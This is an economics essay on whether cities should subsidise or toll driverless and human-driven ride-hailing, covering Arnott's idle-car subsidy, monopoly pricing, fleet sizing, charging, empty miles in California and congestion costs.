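If raising a dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 25 cents, no subsidy is worth paying when cars have human drivers, and only a tiny one is worth paying when they are driverless. Halving the demand elasticity would roughly halve the gains, and a higher elasticity would increase them.

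Hall cites evidence that demand for ride-hailing is very inelastic in neighbourhoods with poor public transport and few cars. A subsidy there would mostly save riders money on trips they would have made anyway. This may be a good way to help poorer households, but Arnott's argument for a subsidy is based on the trips people do not make because the fare is too high.

A membership fee could avoid the tax. Someone who took 20 driverless rides a month would pay a fee of about $13 to cover the idle cars, plus $3.37 a ride. Members would face the right price for each additional trip, but the fee would put off people who travel only occasionally.

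Arnott showed that the first-best fare loses money. The most damaging objection to a general subsidy is that, judging by the example city, the gain from charging that fare seems small compared with the public money required.

### What a regulator can observe

The subsidy equals the cost of idle time, but a city cannot easily tell whether a car is idle because riders may need it or because the company has misjudged demand. Paying for recorded idle hours would reward companies for keeping too many cars on the street. Arnott and Anas avoid this problem in principle by basing the payment on the optimal amount of idle time, which the regulator would have to calculate.

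The idle-car condition offers a way to do this. Dividing it by the number of trips gives

subsidy per trip = ½ × (*c* + *v*) × *w*

The regulator therefore needs to know the pickup time a well-run service would have, and it can check trips and pickup times against the app's records. It should set the payment in advance, because if the payment rose with the actual pickup time, a company could earn more by making riders wait.

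The cost per car-hour is harder to check. If a company's cars cost $12 an hour but it convinced the regulator that they cost $18, it would receive 82 cents a trip instead of 65, an overpayment of about $330 an hour. Arnott points to economic research, associated with Laffont and Tirole, on regulating companies that know more about their costs than the regulator does. The usual answer is to let the company keep some extra profit in return for revealing its costs, so better information also costs public money. Hall treats a similar problem as unsolved for ride-hailing taxes, because the platforms have traffic data that regulators lack.

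Mistakes about the number of cars do relatively little harm. With driverless cars at $12 an hour, having a third fewer idle cars than the best number raises total cost by about 7 cents a trip, while having a third more raises it by 4 cents. An approximate target would therefore do, and it is safer to set it slightly too high than too low.

Arnott's later doubts about regulation were more practical. In 2018 he began a project on whether ride-hailing companies needed tighter rules and what form those rules should take. A student he hired wrote a study of the Los Angeles taxi industry, which described regulators as far too slow to respond to Uber and Lyft. The study and a wider debate about regulating technology companies helped persuade Arnott that tighter rules would hold back innovation and soon go out of date.

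Arnott was writing about regulation in general, but the same problem would affect his subsidy. A payment of $1.13 a trip, correct for human drivers, would be 47 cents too high once a driverless car-hour cost $12. A city that took years to revise its rates would waste a large part of the money. He also feared that officials who deal closely with a company come to share its concerns, and such officials would be slow to cut its subsidy.

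### Subsidising a monopolist

A taxi company's average cost per trip falls as it serves more trips in the same area. Economists call such an industry a natural monopoly, because the largest company can charge less than its rivals' costs and drive them out. Arnott expects ride-hailing to tend toward monopoly, although he says smaller companies may survive by serving particular kinds of rider.

A monopolist charges far more than the first-best fare. In one of Arnott's numerical examples, its profit-maximising fare is $29.32, of which the driver gets about $6. A subsidy of a few cents per trip would not make such a company charge marginal cost. It could leave the fare unchanged and keep the whole subsidy, so its profit would rise by at least that amount even if it chose to pass some of the subsidy on.

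A large enough subsidy would bring the fare down. To sell one more trip, a monopolist has to cut the fare for everyone, and it will do so only if the subsidy makes up for what it loses on its existing trips. At an elasticity of −1.5, the subsidy must equal the full price divided by 1.5. In the driverless city that is $2.87 a trip, instead of 65 cents. The $2.22 difference would be profit, about $4,400 an hour, which few voters would want to pay for. A city could recover some of it by auctioning the right to operate, if several companies bid.

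Hall reports that riders, rather than drivers, bear most of the cost of existing ride-hailing taxes. By the same logic, most of a subsidy that a platform passed on should reach riders. But those taxes applied to platforms whose drivers readily work more or less as pay changes, so the finding is little help in predicting how much of a subsidy a dominant owner of driverless cars would keep.

If all riders value their time equally, the monopolist can raise the fare for a one-minute shorter wait by exactly what that minute is worth to them. It therefore keeps the number of idle cars that minimises total cost for the number of trips it chooses to serve. Capping the fare at marginal cost weakens the incentive to keep enough idle cars, because the company can no longer charge for a quicker pickup and saves money by running fewer cars. A city that capped the fare and paid Arnott's subsidy would also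 have to set a limit on pickup times.

### Riders whose time is worth different amounts

People differ in how much they would pay to avoid waiting. Vignon, Yin and Ke assume in their main 2023 model that everyone values time equally, and cover differences in an appendix. Arnott's derivation still holds when riders differ, if *v* is the average over all riders. Each rider occupies the car for the same length of time, so the fare should still be the same for everyone.

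A company setting its own fares would choose differently, because what it can charge for a shorter wait depends on the riders who are close to giving up the service, and their value of time may differ from the average. Suppose that half the riders in the driverless city value an hour at $15 and half at $45. The best number of idle cars is still 109, since the average is $30. If the riders close to leaving are the $15 group, the company will keep only 81, and pickups will take 2.2 minutes instead of 1.9. If they are the $45 group, it will keep 134. The regulator therefore cannot rely entirely on the company to choose the right number.

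The average of $30 an hour is uncertain. Jokinen cites research that puts the value of travel time at about half the gross wage, so $30 would correspond to an hourly wage of $60. Waiting on a pavement is usually worse than sitting in a car, which justifies a higher value, but $30 may still be too high for many cities. If *v* is $15, the driverless subsidy falls from 65 cents to 49 cents.

People with higher wages generally value their time more, so they gain most from shorter waits. A tax-funded fleet of idle cars could therefore help well-paid riders more than others. The first-best calculation counts a dollar of benefit equally whoever receives it. A city that wanted to favour poorer residents could instead apply one lower value of time to all riders, or spend the money on buses.

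### Unpriced roads

Arnott's case is weakest where traffic is heavy and drivers do not pay for the delays they cause. With a correct road toll, the toll becomes part of *c* and the derivation is unchanged. Without one, the taxi fare has to include the cost of the delay that the trip causes, and if the company keeps this extra revenue, it can pay for idle cars with it. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2005) found in *Regulating taxi services in the presence of congestion externality* that the first-best loss is then smaller than the cost of vacant taxi time and can become a profit when congestion is bad enough.

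Governments in the United States mostly tax ride-hailing instead of subsidising it. Hall cites a count of 51 taxes, about three quarters of them charged per ride and most of them flat. A flat tax adds as much to the fare on an empty suburban road at night as on a crowded street at rush hour. Arnott's argument suggests that a flat tax is too high in the suburb, where one more trip delays hardly anyone and extra idle cars shorten waits the most.

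Another argument for subsidising alternatives to private cars applies when motorists pay too little for using crowded roads. It is often made for public transport, where more passengers also justify more frequent buses and so shorten waits. Parry and Small (2009), in *Should Urban Transit Subsidies Be Reduced?*, derive formulas for the welfare effects of changing bus and rail fares at peak and off-peak times. The argument is much harder to apply to a taxi with one passenger. A full bus can replace dozens of cars, but a driverless taxi that replaces a private car takes up the same road space during the ride and more on the way to the pickup.

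## How many cars a driverless fleet needs

So far in the example city, a driverless car has cost $12 for each hour it is in service, as if cars could be rented by the hour. That is roughly how it works for a platform whose drivers come and go with demand. But a company that owns its cars has to decide months ahead how many to buy, and it pays for them even when demand is low. Part of the cost is interest. Waymo borrowed $5 billion in October 2026, partly to buy cars (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

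### Ranking cars by hours of use

Suppose that a driverless car costs $120 a day whether or not it moves, plus $3 for each hour of use. That comes to the earlier $12 an hour if the car is in service for 13 hours and 20 minutes a day. A human-driven car costs $30 an hour, and nothing while the driver is at home. If the city needs a car for *h* hours a day, the driverless one is cheaper when

120 + 3*h* < 30*h*

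which means when *h* is more than about 4.4 hours.

Sizing a fleet this way means ranking the cars by how long the city needs each one. For example, a city might need 100 cars around the clock, 400 for 18 hours a day, 650 for six hours and 900 for the two busiest hours. These totals include idle cars and cars on their way to a pickup.

| Cars | Hours of use a day | Daily cost of each, driverless | Daily cost of each, human-driven |
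|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 24 | $192 | $720 |
| Next 300 | 18 | $174 | $540 |
| Next 250 | 6 | $138 | $180 |
| Last 250 | 2 | $126 | $60 |

The cheapest choice is to own 650 driverless cars and hire 250 drivers for the two-hour peak, which costs $120,900 a day. Owning all 900 cars would cost $137,400, because each of the last 250 costs $63 per hour of use. Owning only 400 would also cost more, at $131,400.

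Real demand is at least as uneven. In Austin, a typical Monday brings about 45% as many trips as a Saturday, and the quietest hours bring about 5% as many as the week's peak, according to Uber's *Q4 2025 Earnings Autonomous Vehicles Spotlight* (2026). A car needed only for ten hours every Saturday averages 1.4 hours of use a day, so hiring a human driver for those hours is much cheaper. In a later white paper, Uber (2026) argues that drivers can cover peaks and special events "without requiring permanent overcapacity". Uber has an interest in this conclusion because it would supply the drivers, but the same arithmetic applies to any company that can hire drivers by the hour.

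Platform Aeronaut's *AV Rideshare Fleet Sizing*, an investor's blog post, seems to disagree. In its model, the most profitable fleet covers 98–99% of demand, or about 13,600 cars in the San Francisco Bay Area. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because peaks are short and contain few of the day's trips. In the example city, 650 cars provide 95% of the car-hours, and 802 cars, 11% below the peak, would provide 98%. The price responses in the blog's model were chosen partly by feel, so the exact percentage deserves little weight.

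Companies also have to buy cars before they know what demand will be. *Capturing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles in Ride Hailing* (Lian and van Ryzin, 2025) models a market in which a fixed driverless fleet and a flexible pool of human drivers serve uncertain demand. In the example, *h* becomes the average number of busy hours across days of high and low demand. A car that is busy for eight hours on half of all days and idle on the rest averages four hours, just short of the 4.4 it needs.

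### What moves the break-even point

The break-even number of hours is the car's standing cost per day divided by the saving per hour of use:

break-even hours = standing cost / (hourly cost with a driver − hourly running cost)

If the standing cost halves to $60, the break-even falls to 2.2 hours. Below $54, it falls under two hours, and the company should own all 900 cars. Buying a $70,000 car alone costs about $38 a day, so the break-even for that car can't fall below 1.4 hours. Falling car costs would therefore justify owning enough cars for the daily rush hour long before they justified owning enough for New Year's Eve.

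The number of cars a fleet needs also depends on drivers' pay. Few people will travel 40 minutes to drive for two hours at $30 an hour. Once drivers ask for more than $63 an hour, owning a driverless car for a two-hour peak is cheaper than hiring a driver.

How much of a car's cost is a standing cost is also uncertain. Cars wear out with distance as well as age, so a car that works only at peaks may last longer. *Agent-Based Analysis of Competitive SAV Operations* (Paithankar, Jayashankar and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a standard driverless car costs $40 a day plus $1 a mile. At the example city's 20 kilometres an hour, a car in constant motion would then cost about $12 an hour to run. The break-even would be 2.3 hours, which makes the case for human drivers at peaks about half as strong.

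Private driverless cars could become another source of peak supply. *To Own or Not to Own?* treats them as flexible capacity, like human drivers, because owners can offer their cars when they aren't using them. Wang, Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Sharing economy in the era of full automation*, use data from Chicago to model a platform that has a fixed fleet and rents private cars when doing so lowers its total cost, which includes a penalty for trips it can't serve. Much depends on whether owners' schedules fit with riders', since someone who commutes by car at eight in the morning can't rent it out then.

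### Charging more at the peak

The table treats the number of trips as fixed, but a company can change it through the fare. At the first-best fare of $3.37, a driverless trip costs a rider about $4.30 including waiting. With the elasticity of −1.5 used earlier, adding about $1 to the fare in the two busiest hours would reduce the number of cars the city needs from 900 to 650. Using hired cars to carry the riders lost to the higher fare would cost $8.63 a trip, far more than the trips are worth to them. The company should raise the peak fare before it hires any cars.

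People with a flight to catch respond less to price. If the elasticity at the peak were −0.3, reducing the number of cars needed to 650 would take a surcharge of more than $8. The best policy would then be to let the fare rise to $8.63, the cost of a trip in a hired car, and hire about 60 drivers. The higher fare would still reduce the number of human drivers needed by about three quarters.

Outside the peak, keeping a car on the street for another hour costs the company $3 instead of $12, because it already owns the car. At $3, the idle-car condition implies a little over twice as many idle cars for the same number of trips. Riders at midday should therefore get both low fares and quick pickups. A human-driven service can't offer both, because drivers leave when fares fall.

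### Cars in the wrong place

Riders can be left waiting even when a city has enough cars, because the cars are in the wrong neighbourhoods. In the morning, taxis gather around offices while the next riders are at home. Repositioning means sending empty cars to where the company expects requests.

In *Autonomous taxi fleet relocation*, Wang, Correia and Lin (2026) tested this using a simulation of The Hague. Three companies, each with about 830 single-seat driverless cars, competed for 25,800 morning trips that people currently make by private car. Every 15 minutes, one company compared its available cars with expected requests and moved surplus cars to the nearest zone with a shortage. The other two left each car where its last rider got out.

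The company that repositioned its empty cars had waits of 7.6 minutes, about 11% shorter than its rivals', and served about 4% more trips. Its profit was 16% higher when fares depended on distance alone, but only 8% higher when fares also depended on time. Its cars drove 1,745 empty kilometres to new positions but about 1,200 fewer kilometres to pickups. Waits were 16% shorter when cars were repositioned every 5 minutes, compared with 4% shorter when they were repositioned every 35 minutes.

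Hardly any cars were idle between 7:30 and 11:00, so none were repositioned. Repositioning before the rush can put cars in better places, but it can't make up for a shortage of cars once the rush begins. The companies in The Hague also had fixed fares. *Spatiotemporal Pricing and Fleet Management of Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Networks* (Lai and Li, 2022) models a platform in Manhattan that can vary its fares by place and time, move empty cars and park spare ones. When the platform could predict demand, repositioning added little to the profit from pricing alone, but it helped much more in an unexpected surge. Fares and repositioning are partly substitutes, so a city that fixes taxi fares gives companies more reason to move empty cars.

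### Cars on charge

Driverless taxis are mostly electric, and a charging car can't carry riders. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (Afèche, Benjaafar and Zhao, 2026) estimates that Waymo's Jaguars can drive for about six hours at 30 to 40 miles an hour before the battery runs out. Recharging to 80% takes about an hour, including cleaning and checks. If every car kept to this cycle, a company would need about 760 cars to keep 650 on the road.

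Uneven demand reduces the number of extra cars a fleet needs to cover charging. In the example city, at least 250 of the 650 driverless cars are spare for 18 hours a day and can charge then. Slow traffic also reduces the number, because a car with a range of 250 miles (about 400 kilometres) can drive for about 20 hours at 20 kilometres an hour. Charging should therefore add the most cars in cities with fast roads and steady demand.

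Afèche and colleagues also derive rules for which cars to charge. Each neighbourhood has its own battery level below which a car should return to the depot, even if it could still carry riders. Only cars above that level should move to another neighbourhood, and cars with little charge should avoid areas where a low battery causes the most trouble, such as those far from a depot. In a case based on New York trip records from 2025, these rules raised profit by at least 10.5% over a policy that ignored battery levels. Simple versions of the rules achieved more than 80% of that gain. Real companies presumably consider battery levels already, so they would gain less.

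### Serving places with few riders

A thinly populated area needs idle cars even when it has hardly any riders. Under the square-root law, an area like the example city needs 15 idle cars to keep the average pickup time to 5 minutes, however many trips there are. A suburb of the same size with only 20 trips an hour would need about 22 cars in total, each averaging 0.9 trips an hour, compared with 3.1 for each of the city's 650 cars.

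New York shows how much the area served can affect fleet size. In a simulation that covered only Manhattan, it took 4,627 driverless taxis to replace the existing ones. In a later simulation that included the other boroughs, which had about a tenth of the pickups, it took 8,100. The second fleet was about 75% larger, although some of that may come from differences in method.

Companies can avoid the problem by serving only the dense parts of a city. Uber accuses its rivals of creating "AV deserts" in less affluent places such as Oakland. It also told investors that its 20 largest American cities bring in only about 30% of its US bookings, so a service confined to them would miss most of the market. Wang, Zhang and Ma's results for Chicago are more encouraging. If a company is willing to send cars to outlying areas, some of those areas get good service because few riders there compete for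 the same cars.

### What the fleet simulations assume

In the later New York simulation, a fleet 40% smaller than the 13,437 yellow taxis licensed in 2013 served all the recorded trips. The simulation linked trips into chains to minimize the number of cars, using knowledge of future trips that a real dispatcher doesn't have. The 40% is also measured against all licensed taxis, some of which are off the road even at busy times. Much of the reduction comes from central dispatch, so a company with human drivers could achieve part of it too.

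The need to charge raised the number of cars required from 8,100 to between about 8,800 and 9,500, depending on battery size. The fleet of about 9,500 had small 50-kilowatt-hour batteries and was still the cheapest, because big batteries cost more than the extra cars. That conclusion depends on having plenty of chargers.

When one company in the simulation of The Hague increased its fleet by about 60%, it carried only about 22% more trips, and morning trips per car fell from 7.32 to 5.63. Its riders still waited 9.1 minutes because traffic had slowed. The average ride grew from about 20 minutes to more than 24 for all three companies. Wang and colleagues suggest that cities should regulate fleet sizes.

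The slowdown is hard to explain, however, because people in the model who can't get a taxi drive their own cars, so each extra taxi trip replaces a car trip on the same roads. The three companies' taxis also drove slightly fewer empty miles in total on the way to pickups. The results also depend on the assumptions that every driver in the city asks for a taxi first and that nobody gives up because of a long wait. They are weak support for a cap on fleet size.

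Fan, van Essen and Correia (2022), in *Heterogeneous fleet sizing for on-demand transport*, asked how many driverless and human-driven cars a taxi company should have while part of a city admits only driverless ones. They used an invented network with 600 ride requests in the peak hour, all of which the company had to accept. When the company chose which car to send, it needed between 121 and 123 cars, all driverless. When riders could choose, it needed between 160 and 260 cars.

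Most of that difference comes from the assumptions that more than 80% of riders preferred a human driver and that human-driven cars had to go around the driverless zone. A divided fleet also loses some of its economies of density, because a nearby car doesn't help a rider who wants the other kind.

Human drivers were never cheaper than driverless cars in this model, which covered only a peak period. Fan and colleagues charged €1.20 an hour for a driverless car's depreciation, and only for the hours they simulated, while a driver cost €10 an hour. Over a full day, depreciation comes to about €29, or nearly three hours of a driver's pay. If the company had to pay for the driverless car all day and human drivers brought their own cars, human drivers could be cheaper for a short peak.

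Paithankar and colleagues, at the University of Texas at Austin and Argonne National Laboratory, simulated a full day in Bloomington with two competing companies running driverless cars. With fixed fares, the companies had 455 cars in total. When fares varied with demand and the time of day, they had 385, and the share of miles driven empty fell from 32% to 25%.

The smaller fleet under flexible fares mostly reflects fewer riders rather than busier cars. Requests fell by about 14% as well, and both fleets handled about 56 or 57 requests per car per day. The reported profits are also unreliable. Under fixed fares, one company's standard car takes in $593 a day and costs $351, yet its stated profit is $59.

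### How many private cars one taxi replaces

In the 2010s, researchers often claimed that one shared driverless car could replace around ten private ones. Private cars are parked about 90% of the time, so a shared car that kept moving all day could do the work of ten. But many people want to travel at the same hour, and a taxi has to drive empty to reach each of them.

In the simulation of The Hague, about 2,500 taxis carried roughly 18,200 of the 25,800 trips requested in the morning, or about seven per taxi. Riders waited nine minutes on average, and nearly three in ten requests went unserved.

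Cars in real fleets give fewer rides a day than those in most simulations. Waymo gave about 51,000 rides a day in California in September 2026, according to Hubbard. Bloomberg's estimates, which Herger reproduces, put more than 2,100 Waymo cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles, so each car gave at most about 24 rides a day on average. The nationwide figure was about 19 in February. In the Bloomington simulation with fixed fares, the cars that had any riders made between 42 and 83 trips a day, depending on the type of service. The standard cars stood idle for 14 hours a day, which implies that they averaged about 33 miles an hour the rest of the time. Few large cities have traffic that fast. The simulated fares were also very low, at $2 plus 40 cents a mile and 10 cents a minute for one company's standard ride.

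Trips per car also vary widely by city. Uber estimated in early 2026 that a driverless car in Los Angeles made about half as many trips a day as one in San Francisco. If that was still true in September, the averages were at most about 31 in San Francisco and 15 in Los Angeles. Uber also says that driverless cars on its own app in Austin and Atlanta make about 30% more trips than those elsewhere, and credits the human drivers who handle peak demand. A simpler explanation for some of the gap may be that there are few of these cars. A few hundred on an app with many riders will be busy at almost any hour, but several thousand would probably be less busy.

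If a private car makes three trips a day, a taxi that gives 24 rides a day would replace at most eight private cars, and only if all its riders would otherwise have driven. Many would have taken an Uber, a bus or a conventional taxi, so the real number is lower. Larger fleets won't necessarily raise the number of private cars each taxi replaces. Waymo would need 380,000 rides a day, six to seven times as many as in February 2026, for its planned 20,000 cars to average 19 rides a day each.

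## Empty driving and congestion

Every car a company adds to shorten waits also takes up road space, which has so far been assumed to be free in the example city. Congestion cost is the monetary value of the delay that one more car causes everyone else on the road. Neither the rider nor the company pays it, so they have little reason to consider it.

### The cost of one more car

Suppose that traffic moves at 20 kilometres an hour, so each kilometre takes three minutes, and that every car carries one person whose time is worth $30 an hour. If 1% more cars make everyone's journey 1% slower, each extra car costs the other drivers three minutes in total for every kilometre it travels. That is worth $1.50. If 1% more cars slow traffic by only 0.1%, the cost is 15 cents. In general,

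congestion cost per km = (value of an hour / speed) × ε

where ε is the percentage by which travel times rise when traffic grows by 1%. On an empty road at night, ε is close to zero. Near a road's capacity, where a few more cars can start a queue, it can be greater than 1. Slow traffic does not prove that the cost is high, because closely spaced traffic lights also slow cars on a quiet street.

### Where extra traffic would come from

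Lower fares bring more trips. With human drivers, the example city's taxis cover about 11,500 kilometres an hour to provide 2,000 trips, assuming idle cars stand still. If driverless cars doubled the number of trips, they would cover about 22,000 kilometres. The effect on traffic depends on how the 2,000 new riders used to travel. If they took the bus or stayed at home, all 10,500 extra kilometres would be new traffic. If half of them drove the same 5 kilometres themselves, traffic would increase by about 5,500 kilometres, and if all of them did, it would increase by less than 500.

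Even a taxi ride that replaces a private car trip adds the drive to the pickup, about 0.6 kilometres, but it avoids any driving the motorist would have done to find parking. In the example city, the two effects cancel out if the motorist would have searched for just under two minutes. If idle taxis cruise instead of standing still, they add another 1.1 kilometres per trip, and the search would have to last five minutes to offset the added driving.

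The price of parking partly determines whether idle cars cruise. In the example city, a company pays $120 a day for each driverless car whether or not it moves, plus about $3 for each hour of use. If parking cost more than $3 an hour, the company would save money by keeping an idle car driving. Taxis reduce the need for parking at riders' destinations, which Hall notes can free land in dense areas for other uses. But removing all those spaces would also remove the places where idle taxis could wait.

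Driverless cars might also follow each other more closely, so a road could carry more of them. If a fleet drove half its distance empty, each car would need to take up half as much road as an ordinary one to make up for the empty miles. In the early years, though, driverless cars may leave larger gaps than ordinary cars do. Boffa, Fedele and Iozzi (2023), in *Congestion and incentives in the age of driverless fleets*, point out that companies may at first make their cars drive very cautiously to avoid accidents and win public acceptance.

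### Empty miles in California

California has the best data on empty driving because its Public Utilities Commission requires driverless-taxi companies to report their mileage every quarter. According to Hubbard, Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in the state in the third quarter of 2026, and 47.9% of them were empty, up from 41.1% a quarter earlier. The table combines Hubbard's figures with monthly data that Platform Aeronaut compiled from the same filings. The breakdown of empty miles for the third quarter is approximate.

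| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rides | 4.22 million | 4.08 million |
| Miles driven | 28.1 million | 33.3 million |
| With no ride assigned | 26% | 33% |
| On the way to a pickup | 15% | 15% |
| With a rider aboard | 59% | 52% |
| Empty miles per ride | 2.7 | 3.9 |

About 70% of the additional miles were driven with no ride assigned. Hubbard suggests three possible reasons: Waymo kept adding cars during a weak July and August, it was preparing to serve new areas, and its cars may have been poorly distributed while it gradually returned to freeways after a pause of more than two months.

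The average drive to a pickup rose from about 1.0 to 1.2 miles, though more idle cars and fewer rides should have shortened it. A surplus of cars therefore can't fully explain the empty driving. The longer drives fit better with cars being spread over a larger area or waiting in the wrong places. If expansion into new areas is the main cause, the empty share should fall as ridership there grows.

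The share of Waymo's miles that carried a rider had been rising over a longer period. Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* analysed 86 million miles that Waymo drove in California between August 2023 and December 2025. The share rose from 36% in the first month and levelled off at 55–57% from the middle of 2025, averaging 53.6% over the whole period. Empty miles per ride fell from 5.1 to 2.8, so the increase in the third quarter of 2026 reversed nearly half of that improvement.

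Abdelhalim cites an estimate that more than 40% of human-driven ride-hailing miles are empty. Driverless taxis are therefore doing no better so far, although the two figures may differ in how they include trips to and from a depot or a driver's home. In Streetsblog California's *Why robot driverless taxis spend as much time without passengers* (2026), the transport writer David Zipper complains that people in the industry had assured him empty driving would fall to very low levels.

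In the example city, removing the driver raises the best number of idle cars from 75 to 109. If idle cars cruise, the empty share of all driving rises from 23% to 25%. If they stand still, it falls from 13% to 11%, because pickups are shorter.

Waymo's cars seem to spend much of their idle time moving. Platform Aeronaut's table implies that a car spent about 17 minutes and drove 2.7 miles between rides in the second quarter of 2026. The car averaged 10 miles an hour if the 17 minutes include the drive to the pickup. If they don't, it still averaged about 6 miles an hour while it had no ride assigned. A car that parked for most of that time would have driven much less.

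Empty driving also costs Waymo money. Hubbard found that Waymo's remote staff helped a car about 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both quarters, so help increased with miles driven and not with rides. This gives the company some reason to cut empty miles, but not to avoid the streets where empty cars delay other people most. The public can't tell which streets these are. According to the CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*, Waymo has claimed confidentiality for parts of its filings, and the published versions leave out trips by neighbourhood. An empty mile at four in the morning delays hardly anyone, so without that information the total of 16 million empty miles is a poor measure of congestion.

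### What human-driven ride-hailing did to traffic and transit

Economists have compared cities before and after Uber and Lyft arrived, and their results vary widely. Cairncross, Hall and Palsson (2024) screened 2,597 articles for *VancUber* and found 56 that estimated the effect on public transport use, congestion or traffic deaths. The average effect on each was close to zero and not statistically significant. Estimates for public transport ranged from a 39% fall in passengers to a 146% rise, and Hall's 2026 summary gives a range for travel times from 4.5% shorter to 29% longer. Ride-hailing also tended to reduce bus use and increase train use, a difference that the average for public transport does not show.

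Cairncross and colleagues also studied Vancouver, where the province kept ride-hailing out until January 2020 to protect the taxi trade. They compared the city with a weighted mix of other North American cities that had followed a similar path before Uber arrived. They estimated the effect on public transport fairly precisely, at between a 1.3% fall and a 4.1% rise in passengers. Their estimate for congestion ranged from a 6% fall to a 21% rise, which is too wide to rule out a serious effect, though they conclude that the impact on mid-sized cities is probably small.

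Some local studies found clear harm. In *Does Uber reduce public transit ridership?*, Grant and Sturgeon (2024) used ten years of hourly data on San Francisco Bay Area routes and found that public transport lost more than 10% of its passengers in the long term. Technical.ly, a news site, describes an analysis in which ride-hailing was the largest single cause of the increase in San Francisco's traffic from 4.9 million vehicle miles a day in 2010 to 5.6 million in 2016.

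In a survey of ride-hailing users cited by Technical.ly, 22% said they would otherwise have used public transport and 12% said they would not have made the trip. Hall warns against reading too much into such answers. Someone who sells a car because Uber is available in emergencies may take the bus on most days. That person's Uber trips replace bus trips, but without ride-hailing they would have kept the car and driven every day.

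The near-zero averages are a poor guide to large driverless fleets, because ride-hailing was too small in most cities to change total traffic much. It made up 0.4% of American trips, so even a doubling would have been hard to detect in traffic. San Francisco is a better guide because Uber and Lyft were big there. Boffa and colleagues cite an estimate that ride-hailing made up 15% of vehicle trips within the city in 2016. Price also matters, because a first-best fare of $3.37 would compete with the bus far more directly than one of $8.63.

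The shift from buses to trains probably applies to driverless taxis too, since it depends on how people reach a station and not on who drives them. The findings on road deaths apply least, because they depend partly on how safely human drivers drive. *The Cost of Convenience* found that fatal accidents rose by about 3% when ride-hailing arrived in American cities, whereas Hall cites a later study, with more detailed local data, that found 5.2% fewer deaths. Driverless taxis could still prevent deaths by taking drunk people home, but researchers would have to measure the taxis' crash rate separately.

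### Subsidy or charge?

In the driverless example city, the first-best policy combines the 65-cent subsidy per trip with a road toll equal to the congestion cost. A trip involves 5.6 kilometres of driving, including the pickup, so the toll cancels the subsidy when the congestion cost reaches about 12 cents per kilometre. The table holds trips, speed and fleet size fixed.

| Congestion cost per km | Slowdown from 1% more traffic | Toll per trip | Toll and subsidy combined |
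|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | 0.02% | $0.17 | Subsidy of $0.48 |
| 12 cents | 0.08% | $0.67 | About zero |
| 50 cents | 0.33% | $2.81 | Charge of $2.16 |
| $1.50 | 1% | $8.43 | Charge of $7.78 |

The threshold is low, since at 20 kilometres an hour the subsidy disappears if 1% more traffic makes journeys even 0.08% longer. With human drivers, the subsidy is $1.13 a trip and would disappear at a congestion cost of about 20 cents per kilometre. If driverless trips doubled to 4,000 an hour, the threshold would fall to between 9 and 10 cents. Automation therefore weakens the case for a net subsidy on busy roads, even if it adds no traffic.

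If idle cars cruise, each trip involves 6.7 kilometres of driving, and the threshold falls to about 10 cents. A toll on every kilometre, empty or not, would also encourage the company to park its idle cars. A 12-cent toll would add $2.40 to the hourly cost of cruising.

Direct estimates of congestion cost per kilometre vary with the road and the hour. One benchmark is the cost of building enough urban road for one more vehicle-mile at peak times, which the Victoria Transport Policy Institute puts at $1.40 to $2.50, or roughly 90 cents to $1.55 per kilometre. This is the cost of adding road space, not the cost of delay, and the institute argues against widening roads, which may have influenced its choice of figures. Still, delays would have to cost about that much for new lanes to be worth building, and even a tenth of the amount is close to the 12-cent threshold.

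The effects look less severe under average conditions. Carnegie Mellon University estimates that replacing a private car trip with an Uber or Lyft ride adds about 45 cents in congestion, crash and climate costs, because of the driving between riders, and saves 9 to 13 cents in air pollution. The net cost of 32 to 36 cents is less than the 65-cent subsidy, but this estimate applies only to riders who would otherwise have driven. Someone who would have taken the bus also adds the congestion cost of the whole ride.

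Hall reports that New York already charges $1.50 per ride-hailing trip under its congestion pricing scheme in Manhattan. That is 27 cents per kilometre for the example city's 5.6-kilometre trip. A city that charged this toll and paid Arnott's subsidy would still collect a net 85 cents per trip. The $1.50 was set politically rather than calculated from measured delay, so it may be too low for midtown at five in the afternoon.

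The right policy on busy roads at busy times is therefore almost certainly a net charge. A net subsidy makes sense only late at night and in quiet suburbs. This assumes that private motorists pay the same toll. If they don't, the best charge on taxis is lower, because a high one would push some riders back into their own cars.

A toll can also reverse the earlier result that driverless pooling costs more than riding alone. Picking up a second rider adds about 2 kilometres to a car's route, compared with 5.6 kilometres for a separate car. Without congestion, the pooled fare was $4.20 and the solo fare $3.37. Once the congestion cost exceeds about 23 cents per kilometre, pooling becomes cheaper.

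Amin, Jaillet and Wu (2021), in *Efficient Carpooling and Toll Pricing for Autonomous Transportation*, study this connection in a model where riders form groups and split the toll. Without tolls, everyone takes the shortest route and overloads it. Higher tolls lead riders to share cars or accept a longer route. Prices alone can achieve the best outcome if the road network's layout is simple enough and riders dislike sharing equally, but on some networks no set of tolls works. There is little sign of pooling in practice so far. Waymo carried an average of 1.4 passengers per trip in Abdelhalim's data, and those who shared a car were presumably travelling together.

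### A fleet that chooses its riders' routes

A private motorist ignores the delay that one more car causes other people, but a company with a large fleet takes some of it into account because its own riders are delayed too and will pay less for a ride. If the company's riders fill 30% of the cars on a road where one more car adds a congestion cost of $1 per kilometre, the company bears roughly 30 cents of that cost. A toll of the full $1 would charge the company twice for those 30 cents.

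Boffa and colleagues asked what happens when such a company can also decide which route each rider takes. Human drivers pick their own routes, and monitoring them would be expensive, but a company can program a driverless car to take the slower road. In the model, everyone wants to make the same journey, which has two identical routes. Each route slows down in proportion to the number of people using it. People who value the trip more also mind delay more. One company carries a fixed share of the population, and the rest drive themselves.

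Some sorting of travelers by how much they mind delay is beneficial. If everyone travels, the best arrangement puts about 61% of people on one route and the 39% who mind delay most on the other. By the model's formulas, this makes the total cost of delay about 6% lower than an even split would.

A monopolist that carries everyone goes much further, putting 79% on the slow route and 21% on the fast one. The total cost of delay is then 14% higher than with an even split, so riders would be better off if the company couldn't choose their routes. The company crowds the slow route because this raises the premium it can charge for the fast one, nearly doubling its revenue from that premium compared with the best split. It loses nothing on the slow fare, which depends on what the person least bothered by delay will pay.

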